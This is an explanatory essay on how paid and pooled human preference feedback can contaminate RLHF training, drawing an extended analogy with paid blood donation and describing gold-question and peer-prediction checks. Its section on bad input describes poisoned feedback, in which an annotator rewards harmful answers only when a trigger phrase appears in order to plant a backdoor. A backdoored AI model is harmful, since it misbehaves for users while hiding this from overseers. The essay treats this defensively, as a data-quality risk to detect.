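# Paid annotators and pooled feedback data as a contamination risk in alignment training

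## How paid feedback becomes training data

Companies train AI chatbots in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it to answer people usefully and safely, relying partly on human judgement. Annotators are the people who write, compare or rate answers for this training. When an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, that record is called a preference comparison. For the best-known chatbots, most annotators are paid.

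Developers pool the comparisons of many annotators before training on them. Some records in any large pool are bad. An annotator may have misread the question, clicked at random to finish sooner, or tried to corrupt the model. The contamination risk is that training carries these faults into a system that millions of people use, and by then it is very hard to trace them to particular records.

### From the annotator's screen to the model

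Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot drafts two. Letter A is short and polite. Letter B is longer and firmer, and cites a housing statute that does not exist.

According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation that draws on leaked internal documents, OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. One instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves much to the contractor's judgement.

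Annotators usually compare two responses on a scale. Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point version that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers generally reduce the answer to a binary choice before training on it, so a slight preference for A and a strong one produce the same record. The choice is also only relative, so a poor response can win if the other is worse.

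*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison as four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a label of 1 or 0 for which answer the annotator preferred. This format does not record who made the choice, how long they took or why they chose it.

The record is then grouped with many others. Lambert writes that when a developer buys comparisons from an outside vendor, the vendor delivers them in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it, so developers buy more as the model changes. Meta collected data for Llama 2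 in 14 rounds.

Next comes the reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Developers train it on the comparisons with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two letters have equal scores, d is 0 and the chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, d is 1 and the chance is about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

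Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the annotators' choices and adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If A is the better response and the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. A vote for A then widens the gap between the scores with a push of 1 minus 0.73, or 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. At that step, one wrong vote on this pair moves the scores nearly three times as far as one right vote, and A ends up with the higher score only if right votes outnumber wrong ones.

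In the last stage, the main model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The annotator who compared two letters about a boiler never reads these later answers. The reward model scores them using whatever pattern it learned from the comparisons. If enough annotators preferred letter B for its confident citation, the reward model may favor confident citations in later answers too.

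Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before this training as the baseline.

With either route, a developer can't judge an annotator by the finished model. Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix data from several sources, human and machine, so they can learn almost nothing about one person's work from the model's performance.

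### Who supplies the feedback in 2026

Agencies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI recruit contract workers and sell what they produce to AI developers. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses workers from such agencies for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The workers may know very little about the buyer. A former content marketer described in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") wrote model answers for Mercor without learning whose AI they would train, and managers spoke only of "the client".

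Counts of this workforce vary greatly depending on who is included. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) gives Mercor's own figure of more than five million experts in its network. But the company has also said that about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week, 凤凰网 reports. The two figures date from different months, but growth can hardly explain such a large gap. The larger figure probably counts everyone who has signed up. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to press coverage reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, and this figure may also count everyone who has signed up.

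Two other figures give a firmer sense of scale. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from data annotation in 2024, after correcting for people who work on several platforms at once. That total includes people who label images and transcribe audio, and excludes workers in other countries. A single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). None of these figures separately counts the people who compare answers, but tens of thousands active across the industry in any week seems a safe minimum.

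Annotators are no longer mainly unskilled, at least in the United States. In the Oxford Economics survey, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94% said that income had drawn them to the work. Developers also pay specialists to grade answers in their own fields. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But many crowd workers, who take small online tasks from a platform, earn less than the minimum wage, as Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026). Demand is still growing. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI training now brings one agency, Handshake, revenue at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion.

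Other people give feedback without pay. Volunteers vote between two models' answers on Arena, a public site whose main purpose is to rank models. Chatbot users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two answers. Some of this feedback is used in training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), also for Claude Opus 5, lists chats on which users gave explicit feedback, along with data from its employees' use of internal models.

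AI models are the remaining supplier of feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model applies them to compare answers. *Claude models explained*, by Toloka, a company that sells training data, describes this as replacing some human labelling and reports that Anthropic still uses its principles to generate preference rankings. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

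According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI comparisons in the leading companies' latest models is unknown. Anthropic confirms in its documents that it used both human preference selection and AI-generated data to train a model released in July 2026, but it gives no proportions.

Automatic checks have replaced human judgement more completely, but only where a program can check the result. A program can test whether code runs, whether a sum is right, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, and a developer can turn the results into comparisons or rewards without asking anyone. Such checks can't determine whether one letter is kinder than another. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer".

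A great deal of professional work, such as financial analysis or advertising copy, falls between the two because it has recognised standards but no mechanical test. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write those standards down as detailed scoring criteria. Paid judgement has therefore shrunk, but some of it has also moved from comparing answers to writing criteria. A comparison covers one pair of answers, whereas a developer can apply a criterion to every answer of its kind, so a careless criterion could do more damage. AI feedback carries the same risk, since a badly worded principle affects every comparison the model makes with it.

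### Five kinds of bad input

People who worry about feedback quality often confuse faults that have different causes. Here, an honest annotator means one who reports the judgement they actually formed. Eckman and colleagues, who come from survey research, divide answering a question into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response, and note that errors can occur at any step. Honesty concerns only the step from judgement to response, so an annotator can misunderstand the task, remember the wrong fact or reach a silly conclusion and still be honest.

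*Honest disagreement* is the mildest case, and arguably not a fault. One annotator prefers letter A because it is courteous, while another has dealt with landlords and thinks courtesy doesn't work. Eckman and colleagues treat such disagreement as information, and warn that a majority can be wrong about, for instance, what offends a minority. Honest disagreement is on the list because it looks like error in the data. Large projects often collect only about three labels per item, so a two-to-one split could reflect a difference of taste or one inattentive annotator.

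*Mistakes* are honest too. The annotator reads letter B carefully, believes the statute is real and prefers the letter because of it. Mistakes that vary randomly from person to person tend to cancel out as the number of annotators grows, but shared mistakes do not. Lambert lists several that annotators commonly pass on to models, including a preference for long answers and for flattering ones. The design of the task can also produce shared mistakes. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave annotators the same labelling job in five layouts, and the share of items labelled as offensive language ranged from 52% to 59%.

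*Low-effort work* means answers given with little or no attention in order to get the money sooner, such as clicking on whichever letter is on the left. By the definition above, the record is dishonest because it reports no real judgement, even though the annotator may only have been tired. Liu and colleagues show why low-effort work is so hard to spot. One of their models multiplies the score gap d by a number for effort, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). Half effort on a pair with a gap of 1 gives a 62% chance of choosing the better answer, and so does full effort on a pair with a gap of 0.5. From the votes on a single pair alone, a careless annotator facing an easy choice looks the same as a careful annotator facing a close one.

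*Machine-written feedback* comes from an annotator who pastes both letters into a chatbot and submits its verdict as their own. Agencies forbid this, and some of OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs over it. The verdict may well be right, since a good chatbot might catch the false statute that a hurried human missed, but submitting it this way is still dishonest. The developer paid for an independent human check on a model's output and received another model's opinion without knowing it, unlike when developers generate AI feedback themselves.

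*Poisoned feedback* is records that someone submits on purpose to make the trained model behave badly. An annotator might choose letter B because they see that the statute is false. A subtler attacker might judge nearly every pair fairly and reward harmful answers only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, hoping to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when that phrase is present.

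Low effort and poisoning differ in effect as well as motive. In the earlier example, 73% of attentive annotators prefer letter A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If one annotator in five flips a coin, A's share of the votes falls to about 68% and the gap that the reward model learns shrinks to 0.78. If that fifth always picks the worse letter instead, the share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.34. Letter A stays ahead in both cases. This calculation does not cover backdoor attacks, because the attacker concentrates on a few prompts that may have hardly any honest votes to offset the bad ones.

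The labels fit individual records better than people, because one person can do several of these things in an afternoon. A contractor who had trained models for various companies told Cox about sometimes paying no attention and choosing at random, and at other times deliberately picking the worst answer as sabotage.

### Why blood donation is the comparison

The same contractor said of the sabotage, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes", since hundreds of others were also rating answers. That is a guess about pooling, and it may be wrong. Merging many people's feedback could dilute a rare bad record until it hardly matters, or it could spread the effect to everyone who uses the model. A separate question, which arises before feedback is pooled, is whether payment makes annotators less honest or attracts people who were already less honest.

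Developers who buy preference comparisons face two problems similar to those blood services faced decades earlier. In the 1960s, hospitals had no routine test for hepatitis in blood, so they relied on donors to tell the truth about their health. The social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that payment gave donors a reason not to. Manufacturers of blood products also merged plasma from thousands of donors into single batches. Similarly, a record that an annotator chose response A looks the same whether or not the annotator read the responses, and developers pool it with the other records.

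## Two views of what payment does to honesty

The two main positions on payment emerged from a debate in the early 1970s over paying blood donors. One holds that payment corrupts people by giving them a reason to lie and weakening whatever reasons they already had to be truthful. The other holds that payment is neutral, and that buyers get bad blood or bad data because they pay for the wrong thing or fail to check what they bought.

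### Titmuss's case against buying blood

Richard Titmuss made the case against payment in his 1970 book *The Gift Relationship*, which compared blood donation in Britain and the United States. British donors received a cup of tea. *The Gift of Blood* (Titmuss, 1971), an essay drawn from the book, estimated that about half of all blood and plasma in the United States came from people who sold it. Titmuss disliked the trade on moral grounds and also thought it produced worse blood. His argument about quality contains three separate claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

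One view is that payment gives sellers a reason to hide facts that would disqualify them. Blood banks had no test for hepatitis, so they had to rely on the seller's word. A seller who admitted to a past infection lost the payment, typically $5 or more a pint. Hiding it carried little risk, because hepatitis could take six months to appear and doctors could rarely trace it to a particular pint. A volunteer had nothing to gain from the same lie. Titmuss writes that research had repeatedly shown paid donors, especially poor ones, to be less open about their illnesses, drinking and drug use, though he names no study on this point in the essay.

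Titmuss also claimed that payment attracts riskier people, whether or not they lie. Commercial blood banks in New York opened storefronts in poor districts, kept them open until midnight, and drew homeless people, heavy drinkers and drug users, among whom hepatitis was common. In *Blood and Thunder*, a review of Titmuss's book, the economist Robert Solow added that poor sellers were also less likely to know that they had the disease, so they could answer every question honestly and still infect a patient.

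Finally, Titmuss claimed that payment drives volunteers away. In New York City, the share of blood from unpaid community donors fell from 20% in 1956 to about 1% in 1966, while the paid share rose from 42% to 55%. The philosopher Peter Singer thought this claim was the most important part of the argument and defended it in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973), citing Titmuss's figures for two other places. Japan began paying donors around 1951, and sellers came to supply 98% of its blood. England and Wales paid nobody, and donations there nearly quadrupled between 1948 and 1968.

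Singer's explanation is that a market changes what a gift means. Where nobody can buy blood, donors know that sick people depend on strangers. Once patients can buy it, a donation may only save somebody money. One British donor, a machine operator, wrote in Titmuss's survey that blood doesn't come from supermarkets, so people have to come forward. Singer thinks it clear that she would have been less likely to give if blood had been on sale. That is a guess, since she was answering a question about why she first gave.

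Each claim has a counterpart in annotation. An annotator paid per comparison gains by hiding that they didn't read the answers. Easy piecework may attract people who want quick money. People who would have judged answers carefully out of interest may stay away, or lose that interest once the work becomes a job.

### Pay and the annotator's own motives

The main worry in recent writing about annotators is that pay makes them lose interest in the work. Titmuss's volunteers stopped giving blood when other people began to sell it. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that pay also changes the person who accepts it. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that payment weakens a person's own reasons for doing something.

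Santy and colleagues describe a gradual decline. New workers have some interest in the task and also want the money. As their interest fades, the platform offers more money and tightens its control to keep quality up, which makes the work feel even more like an obligation. Workers learn to finish as fast as they can, and some hand the task to a chatbot. Platforms speed up the decline by cutting work into pieces that take seconds, so workers lose sight of its purpose. Because a considered judgement is hard to tell from a hurried one, quality may fall for a long time before the buyer notices.

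Santy and colleagues give Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software as counterexamples, because people there do careful work without pay. They suggest designing tasks that people would want to do anyway. Players of the ESP Game, released in 2004, produced millions of image labels for fun. Where money is necessary, Santy and colleagues would keep it small, or reward people afterwards without promising it in advance. They admit that they know of no game that has supplied machine-learning data over a long period. Unpaid contributors can evidently spoil data too, if they feel exploited. Santy and colleagues report that users of Stack Overflow, an unpaid question-and-answer site for programmers, altered or deleted their own posts to protest against the use of those posts in AI training.

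The psychological evidence begins with an experiment that Lepper, Greene and Nisbett published in 1973. They divided preschool children who already liked drawing into three groups. They promised one group a reward for drawing and gave it, surprised another with a reward afterwards, and gave the third nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had expected one spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others did. The drawings they had made for the reward were also rated slightly lower. Since the surprise reward did no comparable harm, the harm seems to come from expecting a reward while working.

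Psychologists have offered two explanations. People may infer their motives partly from what they do, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason. Or people may need to feel that they act by choice, and a promised reward makes drawing feel like following an order.

Neither explanation applies easily to paid annotators, because the children started with an interest they could lose. Oxford Economics found that most American annotators do the work for the income, and someone who never enjoyed comparing chatbot answers can't lose that enjoyment by being paid. Lepper has made a similar point about the limits of the research. According to *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*, he advises people to ask first whether intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in a task for its own sake, is relevant at all. The example given is a child who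 has to take out the garbage.

Adults do show the effect when the task is interesting. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. When people expected a reward for working on a task, the time they later chose to spend on it fell by 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical rewarded participant spent less time on it than about two-thirds of unrewarded participants. Rewards for finishing the task had nearly the same effect (0.36). Self-reported interest fell much less, by about 0.15. The harm tended to be smaller for college students than for children.

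But these experiments mainly measure whether people continue an activity after the reward stops. An AI developer needs annotators to answer truthfully while they are being paid, not to continue for free, and the children in the drawing experiment had nothing to lie about. The ratings of the drawings are the closest measure to what a developer needs, and they differed only slightly between groups.

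Crowding out seems more likely among specialists. An attorney who grades legal answers may take professional pride in the work, and paying by the item and penalising slowness could weaken that pride. A developer can't learn from the drawing experiment or the 128 studies how often this happens, or whether an attorney who loses interest also becomes dishonest.

### The economists' reply

The economists who answered Titmuss agreed with him that payment gives donors a reason to lie. According to AcaWiki's *Gifts and exchanges*, a summary of Kenneth Arrow's 1972 reply, Arrow held that donors have an incentive to hide hepatitis only when they are paid. Solow likewise accepted that paid donors must be responsible for the growing risk from transfusions.

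Arrow and Solow objected to Titmuss's claim that payment drives volunteers away. Arrow reasoned that a market adds a choice without removing any, since anyone who wants to give blood still can. He thought a new incentive might bring in different people, but he saw no reason why it should make anyone less willing to give. Solow had often missed his local blood drive, but never because a market for blood existed. Some Harvard students didn't mention the market either when the sociologist Nathan Glazer asked them about giving. Solow suspected that Titmuss had reversed cause and effect, and that hospitals began buying blood because there were already too few volunteers. New York's figures fit that explanation equally well.

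Singer conceded that people remain free to give when others sell, but he disagreed with Arrow's description of altruism as a scarce resource that society should not use up recklessly. Singer thought it was more like an ability that weakens without use. He cited an experiment in which people who had just seen a man helping a woman change a tyre were more likely to help another stranded woman. The result shows that generosity can prompt generosity, but not whether seeing someone sell blood has the opposite effect.

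A person can therefore think payment is neutral and still admit that money tempts people to lie. They would attribute the temptation to what is being paid for, not to payment itself. For example, a blood bank that pays by the pint has chosen to pay as much for an infected pint as for a clean one.

*Trafficking in Human Blood* (Havighurst, 2009) builds on a version of this argument that the economist Reuben Kessel made in 1974. American law usually makes the supplier of a defective product pay for the harm it does, even if nobody can prove carelessness. Blood was an exception, because a New York court ruled in 1954 that a transfusion was a service and not a sale, and most other states adopted similar rules. A patient who caught hepatitis from a transfusion could therefore recover money only by proving negligence, which left suppliers with little financial reason to reject sellers whose blood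 might be unsafe. Havighurst thinks Titmuss's findings probably reflect this legal rule more than they reflect markets.

There is little evidence about what a different rule would have done. The Illinois Supreme Court made blood suppliers fully liable in 1970, and a physician who ran a hospital blood bank there reported a marked change in how doctors used blood. The state legislature soon reversed the decision. The equivalent reform in annotation would be a contract that makes an agency lose money when its comparisons turn out to be bad.

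In *The Real Body Shop, Part 1*, the philosopher Jeremy Shearmur (2007) sees in Titmuss's argument the familiar commercial problem of adverse selection, in which the people keenest to sell are those from whom a buyer would least like to buy. A buyer can respond by choosing its sellers. Some American hospitals formed paid panels from their own volunteers, on the grounds that this was cheaper and that paid donors were more reliable. Under another scheme proposed at the time, people would have given blood to a church or charity, which would then have sold it. The donors would have had no personal reason to lie, and a blood bank could have stopped buying from any group whose blood proved unsafe.

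Shearmur adds that volunteers are not always safer. Many early carriers of HIV were middle-class gay men who were enthusiastic about giving blood. Affluent Americans who had eaten beef in Britain were presumably more likely than poor people who sold blood to carry the human form of mad cow disease. These are good objections to the idea that generous people have healthy blood, but they matter less to the question of honesty, because donors who don't know they are infected aren't lying.

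American policy nevertheless followed Titmuss, and in 1973 the federal government set out to make the supply of whole blood entirely voluntary. The sociologist Kieran Healy thinks Titmuss was right that the terms of the exchange affect who gives. But he argues in *Last Best Gifts* that this shows gifts produce clean blood only if some mechanism links how a service obtains blood to the blood's quality, and nothing else interferes with that link. Both conditions were plausible for hepatitis in 1970, but AIDS showed that they could fail. The link between pay and bad feedback could depend just as much on circumstances, including whether the buyer checks the work.

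### Rewarding care with gold questions

Buyers often check annotators' work with gold questions, which are tasks to which the buyer already knows the answer. They mix these in with ordinary tasks, unannounced, and tie pay to the results.

Suppose care costs a worker $0.30 an item in extra time, and 5% of items are gold. Careful workers pass 90% of the gold questions, and workers who guess between two answers pass 50%. On any one item, a guesser has a 2.5% chance of failing a check (5% × 50%) and a careful worker has a 0.5% chance (5% × 10%). The difference is 2 percentage points, so care prevents one failed check per 50 items on average. Care over 50 items costs $15, so it pays only if a failed check costs the worker more than that.

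Honest workers fail some checks too. In a batch of 200 items with ten gold questions, a careful worker fails one on average, and a $15 penalty then falls on someone who did nothing wrong. A buyer who dismissed workers after a single failure would lose about 65% of the careful ones by the end of the batch.

The problem is worse for preference comparisons, because many have no clear right answer. If careful workers matched the official answer only 70% of the time, they would fail three in ten checks, and the penalty would have to exceed $30. Liu and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that gold questions need highly certain answers. The questions should also look like ordinary ones, or workers will save their attention for the checks. In experiments on Prolific, a recruitment website for paid studies, gold questions of this sort revealed annotators' behaviour better than a standard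 survey technique that instructs people to select a particular option.

Liu and colleagues propose a bonus instead of a fine. Everyone receives base pay, and workers who do well enough on the gold questions overall also receive a bonus. This is easier on honest workers. In the example above, if the buyer withheld the bonus only after four or more failures in ten, about 83% of guessers and about 1% of careful workers would miss out on it. A bonus of $74 per batch would then make answering every item carefully slightly more profitable than guessing on all of them.

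A worker can also read some of the items and guess the rest. Someone who reads 70% of them saves $18 worth of effort and still has an 84% chance of the bonus, which leaves them about $7 better off on average than someone who reads everything. The bonus would have to rise to about $336 before reading everything paid best. Liu and colleagues' analysis centres on the problem that people adjust their effort to the test. As the buyer adds gold questions, the role of luck in who earns the bonus shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of questions. Ordinary statistical theory, which ignores such adjustments, predicts an exponential fall.

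People who believe in crowding out will see all this testing as part of the problem, since Santy and colleagues blame tighter control, among other things. The experiments give this objection some support. Deci and colleagues found that rewards for doing a task well also reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.28 standard deviations, while praise increased it by 0.33. The buyer could soften the effect by telling annotators when they have done well, which costs almost nothing.

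Gold questions are now less reliable because a good chatbot will usually get right the comparisons on which nearly all attentive people agree. An annotator who pastes everything into a chatbot may pass more checks than a careful person.

### Scoring answers without known answers

Peer prediction needs no known answers. The buyer scores each worker by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers.

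Paying people to agree would not work, because two workers who always click on the left-hand answer agree every time. One common remedy is to subtract the rate at which the same two workers agree on unrelated items. For example, suppose the left-hand answer is better in half the comparisons, and two careful workers each pick the better answer 90% of the time. They agree on the same item 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong), but their choices on two different items match only 50% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.32. The two who always click left match 100% of the time in both cases and score 0, as do two workers who guess at random.

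This method fails when workers copy their answers from the same chatbot. If the chatbot chooses left and right equally often, two such workers always agree on the same item and match half the time on different items. They score 0.5, which is higher than the careful pair's score.

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to deal with this. The buyer gets a chatbot's labels for some of the items, then looks for agreement between workers that those labels don't explain. On the items where the chatbot chose left, for example, the two copyists always chose left too. They therefore match 100% of the time both on the same item and on different items, and their score drops to 0. If the chatbot picks the better answer 80% of the time and errs independently of the workers, the careful pair still score about 0.2,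 because they often agree on the items the chatbot got wrong.

The careful pair get that score only because their judgements contain information that the chatbot's don't. If the chatbot always picked the better answer, they would also score 0, and the buyer could not tell them from the copyists. A sincere annotator with unusual tastes is also at a disadvantage, since few others share their judgements. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method works under certain conditions, and report that it robustly detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data.

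### Who turns up, or what they report

Both sides accept that payment rewards lying when the buyer can't check the truth. They disagree about whether payment also changes what a given person reports, or only who takes part.

If Titmuss's sellers were more dangerous than volunteers only because they were different people (a selection effect), a buyer can keep paying and recruit more carefully, as the hospitals with paid panels did. Careful recruitment will not be enough if payment makes an honest person less truthful. Checks should help where the cause is temptation, because they make lying less profitable. They would help less if payment had also weakened the person's own reluctance to lie, since no buyer can check everything.

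Comparing sellers with volunteers can't separate these possibilities, because the two groups differ both in who they are and in whether they are paid. The paid panels come closer to a fair test, because the hospitals began paying people who had been donating for free. If those people became less truthful about their health after the payments started, selection could not explain the change.

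## Payment and infection rates in blood donation

Infection rates measure honesty only indirectly, because a higher rate among paid donors could arise if payment attracts people who are more likely to be infected, as well as if paid donors conceal illness more often. Most studies counted infections without asking infected donors what they had known. Researchers therefore have to infer the cause from indirect evidence, such as which donors were infected and how the rates changed over time.

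### Early comparisons in American hospitals

In *Post-Transfusion Hepatitis*, the surgeon J. Garrott Allen (1966) reported on 12,598 patients who received blood at the University of Chicago's clinics over ten years. Hepatitis with jaundice developed in 62 of the 1,854 patients who received only prisoners' blood (one in 30) and in 27 of the 7,497 who received only volunteers' blood (one in 278). The comparison is between prisoners and volunteers, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Allen thought that volunteers who carried hepatitis had almost certainly answered the blood bank's questions truthfully, since they felt well and didn't know they had it.

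A larger study, *Risk of Posttransfusion Hepatitis in the United States* (Grady, Bennett and colleagues, 1972), followed 4,984 heart-surgery patients at 14 university medical centres and separated two kinds of paid donor. Hepatitis developed in 1.5% of patients who received only volunteers' blood, 3.3% of those whose blood came from paid donors known to the hospital's staff, and 5.3% of those who received bottled blood from paid strangers. The last group received the fewest units per patient, so the gap per unit is wider, at roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 cases per 100 units.

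Both kinds of paid donor had money to gain by lying, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference between them. People may lie less to staff who know them, or the hospitals may have picked healthier people. Location mattered too. At the Houston centre, which used only bottled commercial blood, 2.2% of patients developed hepatitis, compared with 4.7% in Denver, which used almost none. Risk correlated weakly with payment and much more strongly with how often local donors' blood contained a hepatitis B protein that laboratories had just learned to detect.

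*A Prospective Study of Posttransfusion Hepatitis* (Gocke, 1972) reported that this protein was 13 times as frequent in commercial blood as in volunteers' blood at a New York hospital. That figure appears to compare 140 positive commercial units with 11 positive volunteer units. The hospital tested nearly twice as much commercial blood, so the difference in rates was closer to sevenfold. Volunteers' blood also carried a risk. In *Clinical and Serological Analysis of Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis* (Alter, Purcell and colleagues, 1975), 108 heart-surgery patients received only volunteers' blood that had been tested for hepatitis B, and 12 of them still developed hepatitis.

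### Lithuania, 2013 to 2020

Lithuania allows a cleaner comparison, because the state offered every donor the same payment and every blood centre had to run the same tests. Donors could ask for about €12 in cash just before they gave blood, so the unpaid donors were people who could have taken the money but didn't.

In *Reducing the risk of transfusion-transmitted infectious disease markers in blood*, Kalibatas, Kalibatienė and colleagues (2022) counted confirmed signs of hepatitis B, hepatitis C, HIV and syphilis in all 796,310 donations from 2013 to 2020.

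| Type of donation | Donations | Infected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time, paid | 28,089 | 804 | 2.86% |
| First-time, unpaid | 155,733 | 1,509 | 0.97% |
| Repeat, paid | 116,504 | 214 | 0.18% |
| Repeat, unpaid | 495,984 | 216 | 0.04% |

(These rates come from dividing the study's own counts. Its text also prints 0.099% for repeat paid donations, which doesn't match them.)

Infection rates were higher in paid donations than in unpaid ones, about three times as high among first-time donors and about four times as high among returning donors. But repeat paid donations had only a fifth of the infection rate of first-time unpaid donations. On infection risk alone, a blood centre should prefer a returning paid donor to a new unpaid one. Testing explains most of this gap. Lithuania bars donors with a confirmed infection from giving again, so returning donors have already passed screening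 at least once, and most infections among them are presumably new.

The yearly figures for first-time donors are even more informative about payment.

| Year | Paid donations | Rate, paid | Unpaid donations | Rate, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18,480 | 2.39% | 15,143 | 0.89% |
| 2014 | 6,314 | 3.34% | 18,754 | 1.09% |
| 2015 | 1,940 | 4.28% | 28,053 | 1.07% |
| 2016 | 1,125 | 4.44% | 24,618 | 0.94% |
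| 2017 | 227 | 8.37% | 21,874 | 1.10% |

As fewer people accepted payment, those who still did were increasingly likely to be infected. In 2017, 19 of the 227 paid donations were infected, compared with about five expected at the 2013 rate. Nineteen is a small number, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the infection rate rose every year.

Selection explains this better than concealment does. The payment stayed almost the same from 2004 to 2020 while Lithuanian wages rose a great deal, so the reward for lying shrank in real terms. If concealment were driving the infection rate, the rate should have stayed level or fallen. More likely, €12 stopped mattering to most people, and those who still wanted it were poorer or in worse health.

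The types of infection also fit selection. Among first-time donations, hepatitis C was 4.6 times as common in paid blood as in unpaid, while hepatitis B was only 1.2 times as common. Hepatitis C doesn't pass easily through sex but spreads readily among people who inject drugs, some of whom sell blood for cash. This evidence is weaker than the yearly trend, because drug users may also have to lie about their drug use to be accepted.

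An earlier study by Kalibatas, *Payment for whole blood donations in Lithuania* (2008), covered 2005 and 2006, when most donors at the national blood centre accepted payment. Paid first-time donors already had more infections than unpaid ones, but the study found no significant difference between paid and unpaid regular donors. It covered far fewer donations, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, one would expect this result if accepting payment had once been normal and only later became a sign of hardship.

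Infected donations fell from 0.75% of the country's total in 2013 to 0.15% in 2019, a period when the number of paid donors also fell. About half of the fall in infected donations came from returning donors, who had lower infection rates than first-time donors, increasing their share of donations from 63% to 84%. The rest came from lower rates within each group. Among first-time donors, paid and unpaid together, the rate fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. That combined rate would not have changed if the same people had kept coming and stopped asking for money. Some higher-risk people probably stopped giving blood, although infections may also have become rarer among the people who came.

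Kalibatas and colleagues had no information about what infected donors knew or had told the staff, since blood centres don't have to ask about risky behaviour after a positive test. They also counted donations rather than donors, so the gap per person would differ from the gap in the table if paid donors gave more or less often than unpaid ones.

### Are people who want cash less candid?

An anonymous postal survey of 7,489 American donors comes closer to measuring concealment. *Blood donor incentives* (Abolghasemi, Hosseini-Divkalayi and Seighali, 2010) reports that donors who said cash would encourage them to give were more likely than others to have a risk factor for infection, with an odds ratio of 1.56. If 2% of other donors had a risk factor, about 3.1% of those who said cash would encourage them would have one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.35, so the true difference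 could be very small.

The survey also covered risks that would have barred donors from giving but that they had not disclosed to the blood bank. Among returning donors, those attracted by cash were 75% more likely to have an undisclosed risk. But only 0.2% of the donors surveyed had received cash, so almost none had withheld a risk to get a cash payment. Some had received other rewards, such as paid time off work.

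People who find cash attractive may be less candid to begin with. Some of them may also have forgotten the risk or misunderstood the question. If the pattern is real, it makes selection and concealment harder to separate, because payment could attract people who already conceal more without making anyone less honest. Careful recruitment would help an AI developer with this problem, but recruiters can't judge candour from a CV.

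### What the reviews add

The most extensive comparison is van der Poel, Seifried and Schaasberg's *Paying for blood donations* (2002), which covers 28 datasets published between 1968 and 2001. Paid donors had a higher infection rate than unpaid donors in 25 of them, and the median ratio was about eight. The gap showed no significant narrowing over those three decades.

None of the studies matched paid donors with similar unpaid ones, so the ratio of eight combines the effect of payment with every other difference between the groups. In Germany, for example, paid donors were also younger and more often students or city dwellers, according to van der Poel and colleagues. A sensitive genetic test there found hepatitis C in 17 of 2.3 million paid donations and 11 of 12.7 million unpaid ones, again a ratio of about eight. Routine antibody tests had missed these infections because they were too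 recent. The donors probably didn't know about them either, so although they could have concealed risky behaviour, they could hardly have concealed an illness.

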